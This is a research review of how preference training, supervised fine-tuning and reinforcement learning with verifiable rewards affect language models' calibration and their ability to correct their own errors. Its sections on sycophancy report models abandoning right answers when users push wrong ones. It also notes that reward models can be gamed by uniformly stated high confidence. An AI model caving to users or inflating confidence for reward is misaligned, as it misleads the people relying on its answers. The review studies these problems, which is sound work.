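In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had a chatbot tell 120 people something false about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, the same chatbot, an expert chatbot or a web page corrected the claim. People rated the original chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 if it corrected itself, and at about 4.8 if the correction came from elsewhere. People evidently accept self-correction better than correction by others, but the experiment did not include a chatbot that made no errors or one whose error went uncorrected. The correction also came later in the conversation, whereas recovery within an answer leaves the error and the correction side by side.

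Studies of reward models mostly concern hedging. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that all the reward models it tested preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), human raters also tended to reject hedged text, although they showed no preference for emphatic certainty. A correction expresses doubt about an earlier line but normally ends with a firm answer, so a rater could dislike "it may be 110" and still accept "Wait, 17 × 6 is 102."

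A reward model can also penalize the extra words. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tracks how a specially trained reward model's score changes over the course of an answer to "What is the capital of Italy?" The answer "Rome" ends with the highest score. The score for "It is Rome" drops at first, then rises sharply when the correct word appears. A corrected answer might follow a similar path and finish below an answer that was correct from the start but above a wrong one. If so, the RLHF formula would predict more correction, but a single question is weak evidence.

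Reasoning models used as judges may even favor signs of reflection. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found that inserting "wait, let me think about it" between two options made these judges more likely to choose the second. Although the phrase was not part of either option, the result suggests that AI raters might reward "wait" even when it corrects nothing.

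A preference for or against corrections probably matters more in RLHF than in DPO. In RLHF, the reward model scores whatever the language model writes during training, including any corrections, even if the reward model's own training data contained almost none.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

SFT has a related weakness, which researchers first studied in robots and simulated driving. In imitation learning, a system copies an expert's actions, so it sees only the situations the expert gets into. A driver who stays in the lane never demonstrates how to return to it. In 2011, Stéphane Ross and colleagues analyzed how the resulting errors build up. If the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step and never gets back on course, the expected number of bad steps over T steps is about εT²/2. With ε = 0.001, this gives about 5 bad steps out of 100 and about 19 out of 200. If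 the learner gets back on course at the next step, the expected numbers are 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross and colleagues proposed letting the learner act, asking an expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and training on the expert's answers. Reinforcement learning also trains on situations the learner reaches, but uses a score instead of the expert's advice. Researchers call both methods on-policy because "policy" is their word for the model that acts. SFT on polished solutions never shows the model the error "17 × 6 = 112." In RLHF, the model in the example makes that error in a fifth of its answers. If the reward model gives higher scores to the answers that correct the error, training makes correction more likely.

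How much more depends on how often the situation arises. In the example, the expected push on the log-odds of correcting is

s · r · (1 − r) · (R_corrected − R_uncorrected)

where r is the correction rate. With s = 0.20 and r = 0.30, the first three factors multiply to 0.042. If training cuts the slip rate to 0.02, the push falls to a tenth of that, so a model that makes fewer mistakes also gets less practice at correcting them. If r is zero, the push is zero as well, because on-policy training can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally.

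On-policy training may be important for recovery but not enough on its own. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that Kumar and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained by SFT to correct errors could fix the errors of the model they started from but not their own new ones. The 2026 paper applied reinforcement learning to models with weak Korean reasoning and tested them on mathematics problems they had first answered wrongly. It found that this training did not bring out self-correction in Korean.

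*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, by Swamy and colleagues, questions whether the argument carries over to language models. A car that drifts can return to its lane, and the drift then has no further effect. A language model can only add text, so it seemingly can't undo a mistake without a way to delete tokens.

How strong this objection is depends on what the training rewards. In a two-sentence summary, a false first sentence spoils the result whatever comes next, and a correction would look odd. When only the final answer counts, a model can recover by adding text. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, all the tested models did so at least some of the time. One model without special reasoning training wrote that a discount was 30%, not 50%, and then recalculated. Preference training falls between these cases, since raters care about the final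 answer but also see everything before it.

Swamy and colleagues also show that on-policy training can help for other reasons. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts using two methods with the same DPO loss, starting model and preference data. In the first, they trained on the original pairs. In the second, they sampled 25 new summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model and trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o compared the results with summaries written by people. The 1.4-billion-parameter model won 26.2% of comparisons after SFT, 49.7% after ordinary DPO and 56.1% after the on-policy version. The larger model showed a similar gap.

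Recovery probably didn't cause this gain, because short summaries leave a model little room to make a mistake and then correct it. Swamy and colleagues argue that recognizing a good answer is easier to learn than writing one, and that the reward model passes on this easier knowledge. Better results from on-policy preference training therefore aren't evidence that a model has learned to recover from its mistakes.

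Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that on-policy sampling helps most when the starting model rarely writes the highest-scoring answers. Corrected answers would be an example if they scored highly, but sampling can help only if they appear in the samples. If a model makes a mistake in 20% of its answers and corrects 1% of those mistakes, a batch of 25 answers has only about a 5% chance of containing a correction.

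### Fewer ways to continue

Preference training can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. If a correction was among the model's less likely continuations, this narrowing could remove it even if no rater judged a correction.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compared SFT and RLHF versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The RLHF versions performed better on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, especially on instructions with several dependent steps, a type absent from the training data. To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts. After RLHF, the summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and overall meaning.

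A third measure, which counts how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. Early tests on instruction following showed none either, although Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures don't suit long answers. A model could lose some variety in wording and still recover from errors just as often, because "Wait, 17 × 6 is 102" and "Hold on, that should be 102" make the same correction.

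Kirk and colleagues tried to preserve diversity by raising the penalty for drifting from the more varied SFT model, but both performance and diversity fell. Later work by Tajwar and colleagues offers an explanation for the narrowing. They show that on-policy reinforcement learning and some methods that push down rejected answers are mode-seeking, meaning that they quickly concentrate probability on a subset of the high-scoring answers. SFT on preferred answers instead trains the model to cover all of them. At the exact RLHF solution, two continuations with equal scores keep the relative odds they had in the SFT model, so a correction would not disappear merely because it was rare. But β, the weight on the drift penalty, is small in practice (Kirk and colleagues used 0.05), and even a meaningless difference of 0.1 in the scores would then change the odds by a factor of 7.4.

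When preference training narrows a model's output by making likely continuations likelier and unlikely ones rarer, it reduces recovery only after errors that the model would usually leave uncorrected. For example, if training doubles the log-odds of every choice, a correction rate of 0.30 falls to 0.16, but a rate of 0.60 rises to 0.69. Chat models probably leave most of their errors uncorrected, since correction was seldom the first choice of Tsui's models after their own errors in mathematics.

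The loss would be greatest for users who sample many continuations and keep the best. If a model corrects an error 10% of the time, at least one of 16 continuations will correct it in 81% of cases. Doubling the log-odds of a correction lowers the 10% to 1.2% and the 81% to 18%. Kirk and colleagues measured diversity from the start of the answer, so their results don't show how much variety is left after a mistake. Researchers could measure this directly by sampling from the same faulty prefixes before and after preference training, as long as they counted continuations that differ only in wording as the same outcome.

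## Overconfidence after alignment training and its effect on revision

Post-training makes language models more confident in their answers, including the wrong ones, and preference training accounts for part of the increase. A model that is nearly certain of a wrong answer seems unlikely to reconsider it, so overconfidence could explain poor recovery. The evidence for this link is much weaker than the evidence for overconfidence itself. Models often repeat their confident errors, but they also give up right answers when a user objects.

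### What calibration measures

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Researchers take a model's confidence either from the probabilities it assigns to an answer or from a number it gives when asked. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), they sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

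Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 95% confident in 60 answers, of which 45 are right (75%), and 55% confident in the other 40, of which 22 are right (55%). The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence helps to locate errors. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. In the example, that would be 67% for all 100 answers. For recovery, it matters more whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.61 for the original model in the example and 0.5 for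 the model that always reports 67%.

### Confident errors in base and post-trained models

*The Alignment Paradox* compared the base and post-trained versions of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions. The models answered with a short name, choosing the most probable token at each step. The researchers counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. A three-token name can meet this threshold even if its overall probability is only 0.86, for example when the model gives the first token a probability of 0.86 and is certain of the other two.

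| Model | Confident errors: base / post-trained | Ratio | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 / 1,366 | 14.1 | 4% / 25% | 0.097 / 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 / 1,768 | 35.4 | 3% / 26% | 0.042 / 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 / 596 | 15.7 | 3% / 11% | 0.018 / 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 / 560 | 10.0 | 3% / 11% | 0.017 / 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 / 2,061 | 19.8 | 4% / 23% | 0.066 / 0.371 |

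Confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common in the post-trained models, because these models gave two to four times as many confident answers and their confident answers were three to ten times as likely to be wrong. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 98.6% as real mistakes, such as the claim that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*.

Confident errors increase sharply after post-training in both the paper's main results and its separate results for the two question sets. The size of the increase is less certain because the paper's tables are not fully consistent. Accuracy falls by 8 to 11 points in the main results but rises in the separate ones.

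The researchers also tested whether the chat template was responsible, by giving three post-trained models a bare question with no template. They made fewer confident errors, but still 4.1 to 13.7 times as many as the base models:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat template | Post-trained, no template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 (13.7×) |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 (6.0×) |
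| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 (4.1×) |

The paper concludes that changes to the weights explain most of the overconfidence, but its own counts do not clearly support this. Removing the template eliminated about half of the extra confident errors in Mistral, two thirds in Qwen3 and 85% in Llama-3. The base models' prompts also included two sample questions with answers, while the prompts for the post-trained models without a template included none. For Qwen3-8B, the ratio with the template is 10.0 in this comparison and 35.4 in the main results, which is another reason to treat the ratios as rough.

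### Which stage adds the confidence

The comparison most relevant to preference training follows the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 through its training stages. Average answer length stays at about three tokens throughout, so changes in length can't explain the results.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of all answers | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 0.28% | 4% |
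| SFT | 258 | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 2.79% | 12% |
| RLVR | 852 | 3.83% | 13% |

SFT multiplied confident errors by 4.1, DPO by 2.4 and RLVR by 1.4. DPO, the preference-training stage, added the most, 363 of the 789 new confident errors. Preference training is therefore an important cause of overconfidence in this model, but SFT and RLVR together added more than half of the new errors.

In the other model line, built on Mistral-7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rose to 655 after DPO. The fall is misleading because the SFT model wrote whole sentences, in which ordinary words such as "official" have many alternatives and lower the average probability. With a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model had slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

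According to the paper, DPO contributes to overconfidence because its loss never quite stops pushing the model to widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers. Further training therefore makes the model more certain even when it doesn't know the fact in question. To prevent this, the researchers limit the gap to 3.8 when the starting model is certain and to a lower value when it is unsure. A pair that reaches its limit no longer affects training.

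One experiment compared ordinary DPO with a version that has a ceiling, starting from a post-trained Mistral-7B that made 1,615 confident errors. After eight passes through the preference data, ordinary DPO had raised the number of confident errors to 2,409, while the version with a ceiling had 1,559, or 35.3% fewer. Accuracy was 47.6% with the ceiling and 43.8% without it. After a single pass, the error counts were 1,630 for ordinary DPO and 1,591 with the ceiling, a 2.4% difference. A small difference is expected because the push has dropped to about 4% of its initial strength by the time the gap reaches 3.8. The ceiling prevents damage from very long training, but most of this model's overconfidence was there before the experiment began.

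### Confidence in an answer labeled as the model's own

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on multiple-choice questions. Average ECE rose from 0.06 in the base models to 0.19 in the post-trained models without a chat template, and to 0.22 with one. The template accounted for about a sixth of the total increase, far less than in *The Alignment Paradox*. The template may matter less when a model chooses among four letters than when it writes out a name.

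They then showed each post-trained model a question with one of its four options already given as the answer, either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. They did this for all four options, so most of the answers were wrong and the model had not necessarily chosen any of them. When the answer appeared in the model's own reply, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how they asked, and calibration was worse.

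Tsui used the same manipulation to measure the blind spot, but with correction as the outcome instead of confidence. The two results are consistent, because a model that doubts an answer more when the user gives it should also correct it more often. But the difference in confidence may be too small to explain the blind spot. The probability that Llama-3.1-8B assigned to an answer being true changed by 13 points, while on Tsui's school mathematics problems the same model corrected 65% of the user's errors and 2% of its own. The questions were different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

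The ownership test relies on the chat template, so it has no base-model equivalent. Without that comparison, it can't show how much of the effect comes from preference training.

### Confidence and the variety of reasons

Overconfidence could also reduce recovery if a confident model considers fewer alternatives. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) studied both confidence and the consideration of alternatives in base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For every question in three multiple-choice sets, they recorded the model's confidence and sampled five explanations of its answer.

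Confidence rose in all nine combinations of model and question set, often with little change in accuracy. On school science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence rose from 49% to 90% while its accuracy stayed at 82%. This improved its calibration because the base model had been underconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence fell in six of the nine combinations, but the ECE based on answer probabilities rose in all nine. Whether instruction tuning harms calibration therefore depends partly on how researchers measure confidence.

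The five explanations also became more alike in every combination. When Proskurina and colleagues kept only the questions on which both versions chose the same answer, and cut the explanations to equal length, variety still fell, but by less. The drop was 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the explanations are nearly the same, another sample is less likely to contain a remark that exposes a mistake. However, the measure compares wording, and two explanations can share most of their words but differ in the step that matters. Variety within a single explanation rose in some combinations and fell in others.

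### Reward models that favor confidence

The reward model used in preference training could make a language model overconfident. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Leng and colleagues in which reward models scored the same answer higher when it had a higher confidence rating. If the reward rises with confidence whether or not the answer is right, a language model can get a higher reward by expressing high confidence in every answer.

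*One Bias After Another*, which found the bias against hedged answers, also tested confidence labels. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and recorded which label received the highest reward. A good reward model would favor "high" for right answers and "low" for wrong ones. The correlation between the preferred label and correctness was 0.35 in the best of five reward models and close to zero in the worst. In one model, the researchers raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 by removing the activation directions associated with the labels, so part of the bias may be easy to fix. They did not train a language model with the corrected rewards, so it is unknown how the correction would affect its answers.

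### Does overconfidence prevent revision?

The best evidence that preference fine-tuning reduces a model's ability to recover from its own mistakes comes from resampling. *The Alignment Paradox* sampled ten new answers, with some randomness, to each question that the post-trained Mistral-7B had confidently answered wrong. The same wrong name came back 68.4% of the time, and the right one about 7%. When a model keeps repeating a mistake, its new answers provide little to prompt a revision.

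But these new answers start from the question, not from the error, so they estimate V(q) rather than V(q,p). If V(q) is only 0.07, the model probably doesn't know the answer, and its failure to correct the error is little evidence of whether it can recover. As a further check on what the models knew, the same paper reports that the right answer's first token was among the five most probable in about half of the confident errors on trivia questions, but in only 21–28% of those on more obscure facts. A short name also contains no working to check, unlike a mathematics solution, where a model can find a mistake by redoing a step.

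The researchers also tested five remedies that need no retraining, including a second look, in which the model reviews its answer and may correct it or write "I do not know". They concluded that such remedies remove at most about 8% of confident errors if the model must keep at least 97% of its confident right answers. The detailed results for the second look vary much more:

| Model | Confident errors removed | Confident right answers kept |
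|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 6.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.0% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 93.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 99.5% | 1.9% |

The Tülu model was highly confident in both its right and wrong answers, yet it withdrew almost all of them when asked to review them. Nearly every withdrawal was an "I do not know", which the prompt had offered as an option, so the model was not recovering from its mistakes. But the result shows that a model can assign an answer a probability above 95% and still abandon it on review.

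The model also retains some information about its errors after DPO. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish confident right answers from confident errors using Mistral-7B's activations. Near the final layer, the classifier's AUROC fell only from 0.81 to 0.80, even after the ten passes of DPO. The model may not use this information itself, but the result suggests that DPO doesn't erase what a model would need to notice a mistake.

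A direct test has to measure confidence and revision on the same answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured both using two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. They recorded the probability that Gemma 3 12B assigned to its first choice, then asked for a final answer. In some conditions they showed the model its first choice, and in others they replaced it with "xx".

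The model changed its mind less often when it was more confident in its first choice, as expected from the overconfidence argument. Across all conditions, it also changed its mind less often when it could see that choice (13.1% of cases) than when it could not (32.5%). When it could see its choice and received no new information, it never changed its mind, and its confidence rose. However, the model did more than copy the answer it saw. In an easy test of which number was even, the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model then changed the answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real, correct answer.

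These results are good evidence that confidence and revision are linked within a single model, but a training stage that raises confidence won't necessarily lower recovery. Training could raise both the model's confidence in every answer and the level of confidence at which it stops revising. The study can't test this because all its models were post-trained, but repeating the experiment on the four Tülu checkpoints would test it.

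Reasoning models are a further problem for the argument. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from each of three such models, and the models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers. They also gave high confidence for most of their wrong answers. When the team trained Qwen3-8B with an added reward for good calibration, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve, because the model almost never stated low confidence and so gave the reward few such cases to reinforce. Yet reasoning models did well on Tsui's benchmark of error correction. The two findings are compatible because the confidence figures describe the finished answer, and reasoning models make most of their corrections before they reach it.

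Tracking how confidence changes over the course of an answer may be more useful. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, the 30-billion-parameter model's average confidence fell from 0.94 to 0.87 when its answer was right, and from 0.91 to 0.65 when it was wrong. The reasoning behind the wrong answers evidently contained signs of error that the model could use to lower its confidence. The model still gave those answers, so even a justified drop in confidence doesn't guarantee a correction.

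### Giving way to a user who is wrong

Post-trained models also make the opposite mistake and abandon a right answer because a user disagrees. Researchers call the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy sycophancy. Kumaran and colleagues measured how strongly models react to disagreement by adding advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. Suppose the first model has confidence p in its choice and an adviser with accuracy a prefers the other option. By Bayes' rule, the first choice is still right with probability

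(1 − a)p / [(1 − a)p + a(1 − p)]

which is above one half whenever p is greater than a. The model should therefore keep its choice if it is more confident than the adviser is accurate. When Gemma could not see its first choice, it kept that choice in most cases only if its confidence was above 0.77 for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 0.92 for one with 60% and 0.96 for one with 70%. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information at all, yet many fairly confident choices changed.

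A model that is more willing to revise its answers is therefore not necessarily better at recovering from its mistakes. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an objection makes it change 40% of its answers regardless of whether they are right. Even if every changed wrong answer becomes right, the model gains 120 right answers and loses 280, so its accuracy falls from 70% to 54%.

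*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) examines how models answer after a user stops pushing a wrong answer. Seven instruction-tuned models answered multiple-choice questions from two sets while a user argued for a fixed wrong option, at first mildly and then forcefully. Shnaidman then tried several ways of undoing the effect. For Mistral-7B on the harder set, the average probability of the wrong option rose from 0.09 without pressure to 0.92 under pressure, and was still 0.75 after the user asked the model to ignore the earlier messages. After this request, the model missed 80% of the questions it had answered correctly without pressure. Qwen2.5-7B returned almost to its starting point on the easier set, so the effect varies greatly.

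The seven models and two question sets give 14 combinations. Shnaidman counted a combination as restored only if accuracy and four measures based on the option probabilities all returned close to their original values:

| Attempted repair | Earlier conversation | Restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for a reset | kept | 2 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | kept | 2 |
| System instruction to ignore the pressure | kept | 2 |
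| Model checks the facts itself | kept | 3 |
| Neutral summary | replaced | 11 |
| Rebuilt statement of the task | replaced | 12 |
| Deletion of the messages with pressure | removed | 14 |

Deleting the false claim, as in the test by Tyen and colleagues, doesn't show that a model can recover while the mistake is still in the text. Shnaidman's test of trusted evidence comes closer, because it kept the whole conversation and added a passage based on the correct answer. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 37% after an ordinary request to reset. The models could therefore overcome the false claim, but only when they were effectively given the answer.

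Preference training may encourage this behavior too. *One Bias After Another* tested reward models on questions they could answer correctly on their own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction from the activations didn't solve the problem, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. A language model trained on such rewards could learn both to express high confidence and to back down when contradicted. But Shnaidman tested no base models, so the experiment can't show that preference training made the models easier to sway.

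The conversations also contained the models' replies, many of which had endorsed the wrong option. Shnaidman notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's pressure from the models' tendency to stay consistent with what they had already written. A model that keeps the wrong option after the user withdraws it may be failing to correct its own error. Deleting only the model's replies and keeping the user's messages would help separate the two effects.

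## Self-checking learned by reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model for reaching the right answer, even if it made and corrected a mistake along the way. It differs from preference fine-tuning because nobody judges which of two answers is better, although both methods can use the same learning algorithm. RLVR makes models write many more second thoughts, but most of these change nothing, and the visible text is a poor guide to how much the training has improved a model's ability to recover from mistakes.

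### How the reward treats a corrected answer

A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward r of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

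Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) notes that all tokens in an answer share the same advantage.

Suppose three of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The exact values depend on the formula for the standard deviation, a choice that *OR Else* (2026) also mentions. Dividing by seven instead of eight in that formula gives +1.21 and −0.72. Suppose also that two of the right answers contain no mistake, while the third contains "17 × 6 = 112. Wait, 17 × 6 is 102" before reaching the final answer, 110. The program checks only the final answer, so all three get +1.29.

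GRPO can also use scores from a reward model or a human judge, and then the style of an answer can matter. Here are the advantages for the same eight answers under the program and two imaginary judges who like polished text:

| Answers | Program: score / advantage | Judge who notices errors | Judge who misses uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clean | 1 / +1.29 | 1 / +1.55 | 1 / +1.71 |
| 1 corrected | 1 / +1.29 | 0.6 / +0.63 | 0.4 / −0.94 |
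| 5 uncorrected | 0 / −0.77 | 0 / −0.75 | 0.5 / −0.50 |

The model still learns to correct errors when the judge who notices them scores its answers, though less strongly than when the program does. Under the judge who misses errors, the corrected answer gets the lowest advantage of all, so the model learns not to correct them.

Answer length does affect training. The usual version of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. If a corrected answer has 20 tokens and one without corrections has 10, each token of the corrected answer gets half the weight.

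Because the tokens share an advantage, the wrong "112" in the corrected answer also becomes more likely. Across many answers, however, training makes slips less likely, since most of them lead to a wrong result. The earlier model slips in a share s = 0.20 of its answers and corrects a share r = 0.30 of its slips. The push against slipping is proportional to s(1 − s)(1 − r) = 0.112, and the push toward correcting is proportional to s·r·(1 − r) = 0.042. The push against slipping is therefore (1 − s)/r times as strong, which is 2.7 times here and 80 times if the model corrects only 1% of its slips. RLVR can reward recovery and still mostly teach a model to avoid mistakes. This fits the comparison by Kang and colleagues, in which nearly all the gains from RLVR came from better first answers.

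GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. *SRPO* (2025), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, found that this happened in nearly half of its groups. With eight answers per group, a model that is right 98% of the time will get them all right in 85% of groups, and any corrections in those groups are not reinforced. *SRPO* dropped questions that the model always answered correctly, which raises the share of groups the model can learn from.

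### Gradual growth or an "aha moment"

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a good test of what RLVR does by itself because it had no other post-training. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek rewarded it only for accuracy and format. The finished R1 is less informative here because it also had supervised and preference training.

Partway through its training, R1-Zero interrupted a solution with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", which gave the "aha moment" its name. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) counted ten words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the model's answers during training. Their total rose gradually to five to seven times its initial level, but "wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

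R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer, so a higher total doesn't necessarily mean that the model checked itself more often per line. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces the origin of "wait" in reasoning models, points out that DeepSeek did not adjust its counts for length. The paper uses a rate per 1,000 tokens instead.

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, looked for a sudden change in a smaller model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a post-trained model, on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They rewarded correct format and correct answers, and used the REINFORCE++ algorithm instead of GRPO. Accuracy rose from 19% to 89%, and over the first 1,000 steps the average answer grew from 500 to 2,000 tokens. Words such as "check" and "verify" gradually became more frequent. The model was already reflecting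 on and verifying its work by step 10, which suggests it could do so before training.

The spike in "wait" and the steady growth in *Logic-RL* may be compatible. Training reinforces a behavior in proportion to r(1 − r), where r is how often the model already shows it, so the reinforcement is 90 times as strong at r = 0.10 as at r = 0.001. A rare but useful behavior can therefore increase very slowly for thousands of steps and then quickly become common, even if the training method stays the same. The behavior was also not new, since R1-Zero's base model wrote some self-checks before RLVR, and *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* found error correction in other base models.

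Liu and colleagues found self-checks more often in R1-Zero than in its base model, but answers with self-checks were not necessarily more accurate. In *Logic-RL*, answers containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" earned higher rewards, while those containing "recheck" or "reevaluate" earned lower ones. Since a hyphen can't improve a model's reasoning, such associations are weak evidence about whether self-checking helps.

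RLVR also doesn't produce self-checking with every kind of training problem. The Kuaishou team trained a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on different mixtures of problems. When trained only on mathematics, the model learned to re-examine its steps and also reasoned in detail on coding tasks. Its answers to both kinds of task stayed short when it was trained only on coding problems, and it developed little explicit reasoning. A program could check the answers in both cases, so checkable rewards alone are not enough to produce self-checking.

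### Why some base models gain more

Gandhi and colleagues gave two base models of the same size identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both began with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

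Before reinforcement learning, Qwen verified its work and backtracked more often than Llama. To test whether this caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to include these behaviors. After the same reinforcement learning, this Llama matched Qwen. Solutions with wrong final answers worked as well, as long as they showed the behaviors. Placeholder text of the same length did not help, and Llama's accuracy stayed at about 30–35%.

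The result supports the view that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. The fine-tuning examples came from the same game, but Gandhi and colleagues got a similar improvement by training Llama further on mathematical web text filtered for these behaviors. During reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned Llama verified and backtracked more over time, but divided problems into subgoals and worked backward from the target less.

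Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A count of self-checking phrases would have fallen, although the model was still rejecting failed attempts.

Preference fine-tuning could matter indirectly, by making self-checking so rare that later RLVR would have little to strengthen. Gandhi and colleagues started from base models, so they did not test this. Xie and colleagues trained both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and saw nearly identical curves for accuracy, reward and answer length. In the 1,000-step runs on Olmo 3, starting from the DPO checkpoint gave better benchmark results than starting from the SFT checkpoint. Neither comparison measured recovery from mistakes, but both are evidence against a large, lasting handicap from earlier post-training.

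### A theorem about backtracking

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove that, in a simple model of reasoning, RLVR can teach backtracking but supervised fine-tuning on perfect solutions cannot. They represent reasoning as a search through a maze. W branches lead out from a starting fork, and the target is at the end of one of them. Each branch is a chain of K links. Each link has a near point and a far point joined by L parallel paths, and a single path connects one link to the next.

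The layout makes it hard to leave a dead end. When the model walks back toward the fork and reaches the near point of a link, one path continues toward the fork and L paths lead back toward the dead end. The pretrained model is equally likely to take any path at each point, so with L = 5 it continues toward the fork one time in six.

Wei and Kim train this model in two ways. For SFT, it imitates the shortest routes to the ends of the branches. For RLVR, it walks until it finds the target, and its reward is 1 minus a penalty for each step. They prove the following:

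| | Moving outward | Moving back toward the fork | Expected time to find the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | always continues | same odds as before training | grows as W·L^K |
| After RLVR | always continues | always continues | grows as W·K |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't change the probability that the model backtracks, because its training examples contain no backward steps. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does change it, because the model enters wrong branches during training and receives more reward when it leaves them quickly.

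Wei and Kim compare the two trained models with each other, but comparing them with the pretrained model better shows whether post-training can reduce recovery. In their simulated case with 15 branches of 15 links each and L = 5, the model after RLVR gets from a dead end back to the fork in 31 steps. The pretrained model would take about 1,700 steps by the standard formula for random walks, and the SFT model about 30 trillion by the recursion in the paper's proof. The SFT model is no less likely than the pretrained one to take any given step back, but whenever it turns outward again, it runs all the way to the dead end and has to start over. In this maze, learning to keep moving forward along correct routes makes recovery practically impossible, even though no training example discourages going back.

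The size of the effect depends on assumptions that don't hold for language models. The model in the maze chooses its next step only from its current position and direction, so its choice can't depend on the target or on which branches it has tried, whereas a language model conditions on its whole prefix. Wei and Kim show that just preventing the model from repeating a step cuts the SFT model's time to the order of W·K·L, which is only L times as long as RLVR takes.

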